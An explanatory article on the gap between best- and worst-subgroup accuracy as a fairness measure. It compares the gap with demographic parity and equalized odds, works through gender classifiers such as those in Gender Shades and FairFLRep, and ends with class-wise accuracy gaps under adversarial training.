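# The gap between best and worst subgroup accuracy as a fairness measure when sensitive-attribute labels are missing

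## What the accuracy gap measures

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as patients with and without glaucoma. Its accuracy is the share of cases it sorts correctly. One overall figure can hide large differences between groups of people, so researchers who study fairness in machine learning also compute accuracy for each group separately. The *accuracy gap* is the highest group accuracy minus the lowest. A gap of zero means the classifier is equally accurate for every group. A gap of 20 percentage points means it makes, on average, 20 more mistakes per 100 cases in the group with the lowest accuracy than in the group with the highest.

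The accuracy gap compares groups, so computing it requires knowing which group each case belongs to. Researchers often use it when a dataset has no labels for race, sex or similar characteristics, because the better-known fairness measures compare groups defined by those characteristics and can't be computed without the labels. In that situation, the accuracy gap can be computed only if the groups come from some other source or the model's task is to predict the characteristic itself, in which case the correct answers also serve as group labels.

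### Targets, groups and the confusion matrix

The *target*, Y, is what a model predicts, and Ŷ is its prediction. A *sensitive attribute*, A, is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or age, across which unequal treatment is a concern. Each value of A defines a group, but "group" can also mean any set of cases that someone has picked out, for whatever reason.

Many targets have two values, and by convention one of them is "positive" (1) and the other "negative" (0). Positive need not mean good. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, use the example of people released on parole, where the positive outcome is failure, since failure is what the prediction is looking for. Crossing the true outcome with the predicted one gives a *confusion matrix* of four cells. Their hypothetical figures for 1,000 women and 1,500 men are these:

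| Cell | True outcome | Prediction | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | failure | failure | 300 | 600 |
| False negatives (FN) | failure | success | 200 | 400 |
| False positives (FP) | success | failure | 200 | 200 |
| True negatives (TN) | success | success | 300 | 300 |

The *base rate*, the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, is 50% for the women and 67% for the men. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of actual positives that the model classifies as positive, TP/(TP + FN), and the *true-negative rate* (TNR) is the share of actual negatives that it classifies as negative, TN/(TN + FP). Both rates are 60% for both sexes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is 1 − TNR.

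### The parity metrics

*Demographic parity* holds when positive predictions are equally common in every group. For any two groups a and b,

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b).$$

The parole model predicts failure for 50% of the women and 53% of the men, so it narrowly violates demographic parity. The calculation doesn't use true outcomes, so even a model with no errors violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ. Pessach and Shmueli (2020) count this as a disadvantage in their survey of fairness measures.

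*Equalized odds*, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced, compares only people whose true outcome is the same:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_a = \mathrm{TPR}_b \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{FPR}_a = \mathrm{FPR}_b.$$

In words, groups must have equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. The parole model meets this exactly, and so does any perfect model.

*Equal opportunity* keeps only the first half of that condition, the one about people with Y = 1:

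$$\mathrm{TPR}_a = \mathrm{TPR}_b.$$

Under this definition, people who truly belong in the positive class have the same chance of a positive prediction whatever their group. Y = 1 must be the desirable outcome, such as repaying a loan or succeeding on parole.

*Predictive parity* turns the condition round and starts from the prediction:

$$\frac{TP_a}{TP_a+FP_a} = \frac{TP_b}{TP_b+FP_b}.$$

Predictive parity requires positive predictions to be right equally often in each group. Of the 500 women predicted to fail, 300 do (60%), compared with 600 of the 800 men predicted to fail (75%). So the model satisfies equalized odds but fails predictive parity by 15 points.

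Real models almost never meet such equations exactly, so evaluators report how far apart the two sides are. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of retinal-image models, reports the absolute difference between two groups for each quantity. For equalized odds, it reports the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps. For more than two groups, *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest difference between any pair.

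### The accuracy gap

Write G for the group a case belongs to, which may or may not be a value of A. The accuracy in group g is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(g) = P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid G=g) = \frac{TP_g+TN_g}{TP_g+FN_g+FP_g+TN_g},$$

where the fraction applies to two-valued targets, and the accuracy gap is

$$\mathrm{Gap} = \max_{g}\, \mathrm{Acc}(g) - \min_{g}\, \mathrm{Acc}(g).$$

Suppose a model diagnoses patients in three invented groups.

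| Group | Patients | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| Q | 200 | 164 | 82% |
| R | 50 | 38 | 76% |

The gap is 90 − 76 = 14 percentage points. The lower figure, 76%, is the *worst-group accuracy*, which many evaluators report beside the gap. Group Q does not affect the gap, which would be 14 points if Q's accuracy were anywhere between 76% and 90%. Overall accuracy is 86.9%, close to the figure for P, because P contributes two thirds of the patients.

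For a two-valued target, accuracy is an average of the two rates from the confusion matrix, weighted by the group's base rate π:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(g) = \pi_g\,\mathrm{TPR}_g + (1-\pi_g)\,\mathrm{TNR}_g.$$

In the parole example, the true-positive and true-negative rates are both 60% for men and women, so each group's accuracy is 60% regardless of how the rates are weighted, and the gap is zero. Berk and colleagues then change the men's figures so that the model correctly identifies 800 of the 1,000 failures instead of 600. This raises the men's true-positive rate to 80% and their accuracy to (2/3 × 80%) + (1/3 × 60%) = 73%, leaving the women's accuracy 13 points lower.

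Unlike the binary forms of demographic parity and equal opportunity, the accuracy gap doesn't require choosing which prediction is favourable. Accuracy only counts matches between Ŷ and Y, so the calculation is the same for any number of categories.

### The inputs to the calculation

Computing the accuracy gap requires a subgroup label for every case. In Ignite, a PyTorch library for training and testing neural networks, the *SubgroupAccuracyDifference* metric returns the largest difference in accuracy between any two subgroups. Its inputs are the model's predictions, the true values, and a required list called `group_labels` with one integer per case. The calculation is the same whether a 0 or a 1 stands for a sex, a hospital or a type of photograph.

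The documentation includes a toy example with four cases. The model is right about cases 1 and 2 and wrong about cases 3 and 4. Cases 1 and 2 are labeled as one group and cases 3 and 4 as the other, so one group has 100% accuracy, the other has 0%, and the metric returns 1.0, the largest possible gap. If the same predictions are grouped by true class instead, the gap is zero, because class 0 (cases 1 and 4) and class 1 (cases 2 and 3) each contain one correct and one incorrect prediction. Without any group labels, the example gives only an overall accuracy of 50%.

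Other tools also require group labels. The R function *eval_acc_parity* takes the name of the protected-attribute column and accepts exactly two groups. *Accuracy Difference*, a metric in AWS's SageMaker, compares accuracy between "facets", Amazon's word for groups. The survey *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) sorts fairness measures by whether the sensitive attribute is known, and places equal accuracy in the "known" category with demographic parity and equal opportunity.

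Demographic parity requires only predictions and group labels, while the accuracy gap also requires the true outcomes. A team that drops demographic parity because it lacks group labels therefore doesn't solve that problem by switching to the accuracy gap, unless it also changes how it defines groups.

### Origin and names

The fairness literature first treated equal accuracy across groups as a condition that a model either meets or fails. Berk and colleagues called it *overall accuracy equality*, defined it as an equal share of correct predictions in each protected group, and noted that it was little used because it combines accuracy on successes with accuracy on failures. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) calls the same condition *equality of accuracy* and credits it to Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, whose Gender Shades study tested commercial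 gender classifiers. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) calls it *accuracy parity*, which is probably still the most common name. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) defines it as equal error rates, which is equivalent because the error rate is 1 minus accuracy.

The accuracy gap is a model's highest subgroup accuracy minus its lowest, so it is zero when the model is equally accurate on every subgroup. *TARA* (2020) defines it in words, and *Adaptation and Generalization for Unknown Sensitive Factors of Variations* (2021) gives the formula. Both papers also report worst-group accuracy and connect it with the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society arranges its inequalities to benefit its least advantaged members. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls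 the gap *MaxAccGap* and computes it across ethnic groups. In PyTorch, it is called *subgroup accuracy difference*.

Where the groups are the categories that the model predicts, the usual name is *maximum class-wise discrepancy*, from Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, although *Prune Responsibly* (2020) had already used the highest class accuracy minus the lowest as its measure of unfairness. The shorter term here is *class gap*:

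$$\mathrm{Class\ gap} = \max_{c}\, P(\hat{Y}=c \mid Y=c) - \min_{c}\, P(\hat{Y}=c \mid Y=c).$$

Some names that look like synonyms for the accuracy gap can refer to other measures. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023), "max-gap fairness" is the largest distance between any one group and the average over groups. In the three-group example, the plain average is 82.7% and P is the group furthest from it, so max-gap fairness is 7.3 points, while the gap between the best and worst groups is 14. "Disparate mistreatment" has conflicting definitions. The two 2019 papers use it for a breach of accuracy parity, while Pessach and Shmueli list it as another name for equalized odds. Even "overall accuracy equality" is used inconsistently. Grazioso and colleagues point to a formula by Purificato and colleagues that has this name but adds up how often each kind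 of *prediction* is right, which is closer to predictive parity. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which formula each paper uses.

### Two situations in which researchers propose it

The first is the absence of labels. In *Efficient DNN-Powered Software with Fair Sparse Models*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) study how fairness changes when engineers prune a neural network, which means deleting parts of it to make it smaller and faster. They regard demographic parity and equal opportunity as the common metrics for datasets with sensitive features. But they work mostly with image and language tasks, which they observe usually have no explicit sensitive attribute and no outcome that counts as favourable treatment, and so lack the information that both metrics need. They therefore treat the classes as groups and report the class gap and the variance of accuracy across classes.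 Their example is a face-recognition program in which each class is one user, so a user whom the program recognises much less reliably than the rest receives worse service. Classes are one kind of *stand-in group*, a group formed without demographic labels and used in place of a demographic group. Stand-in groups can also come from other records about the same cases, or from an algorithm that clusters similar cases.

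In the other situation, the sensitive attribute is also the target. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds and adjusts the network connections that contribute most to unfair behaviour, and tests it partly on face photographs. It covers sensitive attributes that are "either the same as or different from" the target, and one of its measures is "predictive quality parity", the difference in accuracy between subgroups. When a model predicts gender from a face and the concern is unequal treatment by gender, the true values of Y are the demographic labels, so no labels are missing. If such a model correctly classifies 960 of 1,000 women and 990 of 1,000 men, its accuracy gap across gender is 3 percentage points. This is also its class gap, and calculating it requires only true and predicted gender.

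## When the sensitive attribute is what the model predicts

A gender classifier takes a photo of a face and outputs "male" or "female". When we test whether it works better for men than for women, the sensitive attribute A and the target Y are the same variable. Several parity metrics can't be computed in this case, even though no labels are missing, because they compare people who have the same true outcome but belong to different groups, and no such people exist when A = Y.

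### What happens to each metric

Let 1 stand for men and 0 for women. The true-positive rate (TPR) is then the share of men the classifier labels male, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of women it labels female.

The first half of equalized odds requires that

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=0).$$

The left side is the TPR. The right side is calculated over people with Y = 1 and A = 0, whom the dataset would have to record as both male and female. There are none, so the calculation divides zero by zero. The false-positive half is also undefined, because it requires people with Y = 0 and A = 1. Equal opportunity uses only the true-positive half, so it is undefined too.

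Demographic parity ignores true outcomes and therefore still has a value. The classifier gives the label "male" to a share TPR of the men and a share 1 − TNR of the women, and the difference is

$$\mathrm{TPR} - (1-\mathrm{TNR}) = \mathrm{TPR} + \mathrm{TNR} - 1.$$

When a model predicts gender, its demographic parity gap equals Youden's index, which medical statisticians use to rate diagnostic tests. Higher values mean a better test but a larger fairness violation. A perfect classifier scores 1, the largest possible violation of demographic parity, and a coin flip scores 0. Disparate impact, the ratio version of the metric, divides the rate of "male" predictions among women by the rate among men. It is 0 for the perfect classifier and 1, its ideal value, for the coin flip. A gender classifier that satisfies demographic parity is useless because its predictions are independent of gender.

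Predictive parity fails differently. The label "male" is always right for a man and wrong for a woman, so any classifier that gives it to at least one person of each sex has 100% precision among men and 0% among women, regardless of its overall accuracy. If a classifier labels no women male, as is true of a perfect one, precision among women is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

The accuracy gap survives. The base rate is 1 among men and 0 among women, so accuracy is simply TPR for men and TNR for women:

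$$\mathrm{Gap} = |\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{TNR}|.$$

The table shows the results of both remaining formulas for four classifiers. The third is the earlier example, which classifies 990 of 1,000 men and 960 of 1,000 women correctly.

| Classifier | Men correct | Women correct | Demographic parity difference | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 points |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0 points |
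| Earlier example | 99% | 96% | 0.95 | 3 points |
| Labels everyone male | 100% | 0% | 0.00 | 100 points |

The demographic parity difference depends on the sum of the accuracies for men and women, so it measures how well the classifier separates the two groups. The gap is the difference between those accuracies, and it measures how unevenly the classifier's errors fall across the groups.

### FairFLRep's two settings

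Openja and colleagues call the setting SettSame when the sensitive attribute (A) is also the attribute the model predicts (Y), and SettDiff when the two differ, as when a model predicts gender and the groups are Black and white people. Their repair method, FairFLRep, covers both settings.

The illustration of SettSame has ten faces, five of men and five of women. The model correctly classifies four of the men and two of the women, so its accuracy is 80% for men and 40% for women, a gap of 40 percentage points. It labels 80% of the men and 60% of the women male, so the demographic parity difference is 0.2.

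Changing a single prediction can move the two measures in opposite directions. If the model gets one more woman right, the accuracy gap shrinks to 20 points but the demographic parity difference doubles to 0.4. If it gets one more woman wrong, it labels 80% of both sexes male, so demographic parity holds exactly while the accuracy gap grows to 60 points. Someone tuning this model for demographic parity could therefore make it even less accurate for women.

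The first stage of FairFLRep, which looks for the connections responsible for unfairness, avoids this problem. For each group, it compares the share of the sample that is in the group and misclassified with the share expected if errors were independent of gender. In the ten-face example, the expected share is 5/10 × 4/10 = 0.2 for both women and men, while the observed shares are 0.3 for women and 0.1 for men. Dividing expected by observed gives 0.67 for women and 2 for men, and the ratio of the second to the first is 3. Group size cancels out, so this ratio equals the women's error rate (3/5) divided by the men's (1/5). A matching calculation for correct predictions gives 2, the men's accuracy divided by the women's, and both ratios make sense when A = Y.

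The second stage, in which a search algorithm adjusts the chosen connections to minimise a fairness metric, is more problematic. The user picks the metric from four: statistical parity difference (also called demographic parity difference), disparate impact, a true-positive-rate comparison (abbreviated to EOD in the paper) and a false-positive-rate comparison. In the SettSame experiments, Openja and colleagues trained two kinds of network on four face datasets and reported all four metrics, along with accuracy for women, for men and overall. They refer to the same definitions for both settings, and their definitions of the EOD and false-positive metrics condition on both gender and true class. Taken literally, those two metrics are undefined in SettSame because some of the groups are empty, so the published values must come from another formula or from a rule for handling empty groups. One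 natural candidate is a formula that treats each gender in turn as the positive class, which would make the difference in true-positive rates equal to the accuracy gap between women and men.

The other two metrics, demographic parity difference and disparate impact, can be computed, but they get worse as a gender classifier becomes more accurate. Openja and colleagues cite a repaired network with median accuracies of 70% for women and 72% for men as an example of balanced performance. By their definitions, a model with those accuracies has a demographic parity difference of 0.42 and a disparate impact of 0.30/0.72, or 0.42, which is 0.58 away from the ideal of 1. They apply the "80% rule" from US employment guidelines, which treats a distance above 0.2 as unfair, and they count distances of 0.24 to 0.40 as significant unfairness in some models repaired with Arachne, an earlier method. Under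 the same rule, their balanced model would be even more unfair. A gender classifier can pass the rule only if the average of its accuracies for men and women is 60% or less.

This makes the headline comparison hard to interpret. FairFLRep beat Arachne on the chosen fairness metric in 29 of 32 comparisons and lost three, while on overall accuracy it won ten and lost 19. Half of the 32 comparisons used metrics that give better scores to poor classification when A = Y, and the other half used metrics that are undefined in that case under the stated definitions. The separate accuracies for women and men are better evidence, and on three of the four datasets they were closer together with FairFLRep than with Arachne.

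### Closing the gap with a threshold

The main weakness of the accuracy gap in the two-class case is that it can be zero even when the classifier is poor, as with the coin flip in the table above. Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Suppose a face gets the label "male" if its score is above the threshold. With the threshold below every score, every man is classified correctly and every woman incorrectly, so TPR − TNR is +100 points. With the threshold above every score, it is −100. The difference never increases as the threshold rises, so it has to cross zero somewhere in between. On a finite test set it moves in steps, but if the scores are finely graded, some threshold brings the gap to about zero, however poorly the scores separate men from women.

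In two invented models, the scores for each sex follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Men score 0.2 higher than women on average in the poor model and 4 higher in the good one.

| Model | Threshold above women's average | Men correct | Women correct | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.1 | 54.0% | 54.0% | 0 points |
| Good | 2 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0 points |
| Good | 1 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 15.7 points |

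The good model is far more accurate for both sexes at both thresholds. Judged by the gap alone, though, it only equals the poor model at its best threshold and is worse at the other.

The gap can also shrink without anyone changing a threshold. *FairGRAPE* (Lin, Kim and Joo, 2022) measured how pruning affects different groups. On the UTKFace dataset, the unpruned gender classifier was right for 92.4% of men and 94.8% of women. After a standard pruning method removed 90% of its connections, it was right for 83.7% of men and 83.3% of women. The gap fell from 2.4 points to 0.4, while accuracy dropped by 8.7 points for men and 11.5 for women.

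FairFLRep can have the same problem because its search minimises the fairness metric without explicitly considering overall accuracy. Openja and colleagues acknowledge that a repair can make previously correct predictions wrong, so they check accuracy separately.

The simplest protection is to publish both accuracies, or at least the lower one beside the gap. In the invented example, worst-group accuracy is 54.0% for the poor model and 97.7% or 84.1% for the good one, so it ranks the good model higher in either case. A large gap can still do harm even if a different threshold would have spread the mistakes evenly, because people who use a finished product get the threshold the developer chose, and that threshold may produce many more mistakes about women.

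### Adding a second attribute

Parity metrics work again if the groups come from an attribute other than the target. Openja and colleagues illustrate SettDiff with ten more faces. The model still predicts gender, but the groups are Black and white people. The model is right about two of the four white men, one of the two white women, the only Black man and two of the three Black women. Each combination of gender and race includes at least one person, so every metric can be computed. The table compares the two examples.

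| Measure | Groups by gender | Groups by race |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | men 80%, women 40% | Black 75%, white 50% |
| Accuracy gap | 40 points | 25 points |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.20 | 0 |
| Difference in true-positive rates | undefined | 0.50 |
| Difference in false-positive rates | undefined | 0.17 |
| Predictive parity difference | 1 for almost any classifier | 0.17 |

Ten faces are too few to support a conclusion about a real model, but they are enough to show that the calculations work. Demographic parity also makes sense here, because there is no reason for a gender classifier to label more faces male in one race than in another if the sexes are equally common in both.

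However, equalized odds across race compares Black men with white men and Black women with white women, so it can't show whether the classifier works as well for women as for men. Dividing people by both gender and race leaves empty cells again, because everyone in the group "Black women" has the same true gender. Unlike group accuracy, equalized odds therefore can't be used to compare, say, Black women with white men.

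### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested whether commercial gender classifiers were equally accurate for women and men with lighter and darker skin. Existing face datasets were poorly suited to this test. In two that it examined, IJB-A and Adience, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, and darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A.

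Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, with official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments have a high share of women and their typical skin colours contrast. The benchmark is 44.6% female and 46.4% darker-skinned. They preferred skin type to race because racial categories vary between countries and cover a wide range of appearances. Three annotators labeled each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, and a surgical dermatologist made the final decision. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The gender labels were based on names, titles and appearance, and were binary because the commercial systems offered only two answers.

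In April and May 2017, they ran the photographs through systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives error rates, with gaps calculated across the four combined groups.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker-skinned | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter-skinned | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
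| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| **Accuracy gap** | **20.8 points** | **33.8 points** | **34.4 points** |

The largest gap, 34.4 points, was between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men in IBM's system. Splitting by gender alone would have given IBM a gap of 14.7 points, and by skin type alone, 19.2 points. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but accounted for 61.0% to 72.4% of the errors, depending on the system.

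Image quality was a rival explanation, because most of the darker-skinned people came from African parliaments, whose photographs tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South African members, who included both lighter- and darker-skinned people and had photographs of more consistent quality. Error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, close to the full results. All of Microsoft's errors on this subset were on darker-skinned women. The check is persuasive, although the figures for lighter-skinned people are based on only 91 of the 437 members.

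The companies' thresholds may explain some of the gaps, but not all of them. Buolamwini and Gebru criticised all three companies for returning a label without the probability of each gender, which left customers unable to try other thresholds. A different threshold might well have reduced Face++'s gap between the sexes, since almost all its errors were women labeled male. But Microsoft's and IBM's systems made more mistakes about darker-skinned women than lighter-skinned women, and more about darker-skinned men than lighter-skinned men. Moving a single threshold helps one sex at the expense of the other, so it can't remove both disadvantages, which means these systems were worse at telling men and women apart when they had darker skin.

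Because skin type is a second attribute, the published error rates also allow a check of equalized odds. With "female" as the positive class, the true-positive rates for darker- and lighter-skinned women differ by 19.1 percentage points for Microsoft, 28.5 for Face++ and 27.6 for IBM. The false-positive rates, which concern men, differ by 6.0, 0.1 and 11.7 points. The demographic parity gap is much smaller. Microsoft's system labeled roughly 40% of darker-skinned people and 43% of lighter-skinned people female, a difference of only 3 points, because men misclassified as women partly offset women misclassified as men.

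The row names in the original results can mislead anyone repeating these calculations. Buolamwini and Gebru label the accuracy figures "positive predictive value", but the numbers fit group accuracy. Weighting Microsoft's 89.3% for women and 97.4% for men by their shares of the benchmark reproduces the overall 93.7% to within 0.1 point. The row labeled "TPR" fits precision instead, so a reader who treated it as true positive rates would test predictive parity when they meant to test equalized odds.

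The companies responded quickly. Quartz reported that IBM tested a new version of its software on a similar set of images and found an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women. That is about a tenth of the original figure, but IBM ran the test itself and used different photographs, so the result is weaker evidence than an independent test on the same benchmark.

### How later studies measure it

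Later work on face classifiers follows no common practice. *FineFACE* (Manzoor and Rattani, 2024) used different metrics for different targets. For a gender classifier, it compared accuracy across combinations of race and gender, and reported the ratio of best to worst accuracy and the standard deviation. On the FairFace dataset, the baseline network's accuracy ranged from 98.1% for Indian men down to 82.4% for Black women, a gap of 15.7 points. The paper's own model, which combines fine detail such as edges with larger features of the face, ranged from 97.2% to 95.1%. This reduced the gap to 2.1 points, while overall accuracy rose from 93.2% to 96.4%. Most of the narrowing came from gains among the worst-served groups, such as Black women, whose accuracy rose to 96.2%. Accuracy fell slightly for the three best-served groups, from 98.1% to 96.6% for Indian men, from 97.8% to 96.1% for Middle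 Eastern men and from 97.2% to 97.0% for East Asian men.

For 13 other targets, including eyeglasses, smiling and black hair, Manzoor and Rattani kept gender as the sensitive attribute and reported equal opportunity and equalized odds as well as group accuracies. The average violation of equal opportunity fell from 12.5 to 1.2. The change of metric is consistent with the derivation above, but they cite comparability with earlier studies as their reason. Their main comparison with other gender classifiers reports accuracy by race only, and they could have used equalized odds there too.

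An absolute gap also conceals which group the model classifies less accurately. In their results, the baseline gender classifier was more accurate for men than for women in all seven races on FairFace. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the same model correctly classified 90.6% of men and 94.9% of women. The 4.3-point gap alone does not show this reversal, so a report of a gender gap needs to name the group with lower accuracy.

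Lin and colleagues note that output classes and sensitive groups may overlap. They examine cases with and without overlap, and use the spread of group accuracy in both. Their method, FairGRAPE, estimates how much each connection in a network matters to each group and tries to preserve the balance between groups while pruning. One experiment pruned 99% of the connections from a classifier that assigns faces to seven racial categories, so that A = Y with seven values instead of two.

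| Race classifier | Overall accuracy | Best group | Worst group | Gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 72.0% | Black, 83.2% | Hispanic, 59.6% | 23.6 points | 8.0 |
| Pruned by size of weight | 47.9% | East Asian, 78.3% | Hispanic, 8.6% | 69.7 points | 26.9 |
| Pruned with FairGRAPE | 65.1% | Black, 80.3% | Hispanic, 47.5% | 32.8 points | 13.4 |

Pruning by weight size, a common method on mobile devices, left the classifier almost unable to recognise Hispanic faces but barely affected its recognition of East Asian ones. Overall accuracy fell by 24 points, much less than the 51-point fall for one group. Lin and colleagues also tried FairGRAPE without race labels, using clusters of similar images as stand-in groups during pruning and the real labels only for evaluation. The standard deviation was 14.1, nearly as low as with the real labels, although the gap was somewhat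 larger at 37.6 points.

The FairGRAPE paper reports the spread of accuracy losses as well as the spread of accuracy, to show how unequally pruning hurt each group compared with the original model. This helps to interpret the UTKFace example above, where pruning almost closed the gender gap by reducing women's accuracy more than men's. The standard deviation of accuracy fell from 1.68 to 0.34, but the standard deviation of the losses was 2.01, higher than FairGRAPE's 1.36. The spread of losses can also be small when every group loses a lot of accuracy, so it doesn't replace the accuracies themselves.

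The terminology can be confusing as well. Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, define equalized odds correctly and then, "to simplify evaluation", substitute a formula that amounts to

$$\epsilon = \log\frac{\max_{g}\, \mathrm{Acc}(g)}{\min_{g}\, \mathrm{Acc}(g)}.$$

This measure is a ratio version of the accuracy gap: the logarithm of the highest group accuracy divided by the lowest. It doesn't test equalized odds, because it never separates people by their true outcome. The paper doesn't report values of the measure, but it does report true-positive rates for women and men of each race, which show how much using it in place of equalized odds can matter. A classifier trained on UTKFace was right about 55.0% of Black women and 92.5% of Black men, compared with 86.5% of Southeast Asian women and 65.0% of Southeast Asian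 men. If each race has equal numbers of women and men, accuracy is 73.8% for Black people and 75.8% for Southeast Asian people, a difference of only 2 points. But equalized odds is badly violated, because the rates differ by 31.5 points for women and by 27.5 points in the opposite direction for men. If the groups are women and men instead of races, the formula becomes |log(TPR/TNR)|, which is a reasonable measure in a case where equalized odds is undefined.

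## When the prediction classes serve as the groups

Every labeled test set records the true class of each case, so anyone can calculate a classifier's accuracy for each class without knowing anything about the people involved. This makes the class gap, the accuracy of the best-recognised class minus that of the worst, the most common substitute for a gap between demographic groups. The class gap measures unequal treatment of people directly when each class is a person or a social group. Otherwise it can only measure it indirectly, and whether it does depends on how the unlabeled groups are spread across the classes.

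### From adversarial robustness to fairness

Much of the early work on class gaps concerned adversarial attacks, which make a classifier give the wrong answer by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Researchers had mostly judged this defence by its average accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured accuracy for each class and described smaller differences between classes as a kind of fairness. They were partly concerned about practical risks, since a self-driving car with good average accuracy is still dangerous if it recognises humans badly.

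Tian and colleagues, who named the maximum class-wise discrepancy, paired it with a second measure, *class-wise variance*:

$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}(a_c-\bar{a})^2,$$

where $a_c$ is the accuracy for class c, $\bar{a}$ is the plain average over classes and C is the number of classes. Suppose nine classes have 90% accuracy and one has 50%. The class gap is 40 points and the variance is 144. If five classes have 90% and five have 50%, the gap is still 40 but the variance rises to 400, because many more classes are far from the average. The variance can never exceed a quarter of the squared gap. With two classes it always equals that quarter, so it adds no information.

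Tian and colleagues measured the class gap on six image benchmarks, first with ordinary training and then with adversarial training.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, ordinary images | Adversarial training, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.0 points | 6.0 points |
| SVHN (photographed digits) | 5.5 | 37.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (vehicles and animals) | 10.8 | 52.8 |
| STL-10 (vehicles and animals) | 36.1 | 51.0 |
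| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 30.0 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 68.0 | 78.0 |

The table's two columns differ in both training and test images, so we can't tell from them whether adversarial training widens the gap on unattacked images. Benz and colleagues tested this separately on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The worst class was about 9 points below overall accuracy after ordinary training and about 30 points below it after adversarial training, while overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 78.9%. Adversarial training therefore makes accuracy less even across classes, with the hardest classes losing the most.

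The figures for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are probably too low. Tian and colleagues plotted only 12 randomly chosen classes from each, and if the table uses the same sample, it may well miss the best and worst classes. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, found that a standard ImageNet network correctly classified 100% of the images in its best class and 16% in its worst, a gap of 84 points.

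### Why some classes are harder than others

These gaps appear even when every class has the same number of training images, as in CIFAR-10, so rarity doesn't explain them. Benz and colleagues tested whether network design was responsible. For each network, they listed how far each class's accuracy was above or below the average, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, the similarity between different designs was always above 0.93. Changing the training algorithm and its settings made even less difference, with similarities above 0.97. The same classes are hard for almost every network, which suggests that the dataset is the cause.

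Their explanation is that some classes look alike. On CIFAR-10, networks confuse cats with dogs about as often as dogs with cats, and those two classes have the lowest accuracy. An experiment by Tian and colleagues supports this. Under attack, their network labeled 200 cat images "dog". A new network trained without dog images got 119 of the 200 right. In another experiment, they relaxed the training penalty that protects dog images against attack. Accuracy under attack rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs, so dogs lost slightly more than cats gained.

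The class gap therefore depends on how finely a dataset's designers divide its categories. If the designers of CIFAR-10 had combined cats and dogs into one class, "pets", the most common confusion would have disappeared without any improvement in the network. Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers for several specialised datasets from the same pretrained model. Accuracy averaged 97.4% for the easiest third of pet breeds and 79.7% for the hardest third. For types of aircraft, the averages were 65.7% and 8.4%. The aircraft gap is more than three times as large as the pet gap, but this doesn't mean the aircraft classifier is three times as unfair.

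Comparing models on the same classes is more informative because the difficulty of the classes stays fixed. If one model has a much larger gap than another on CIFAR-10, the difference must come from the models or their training.

### Two ways to narrow the gap

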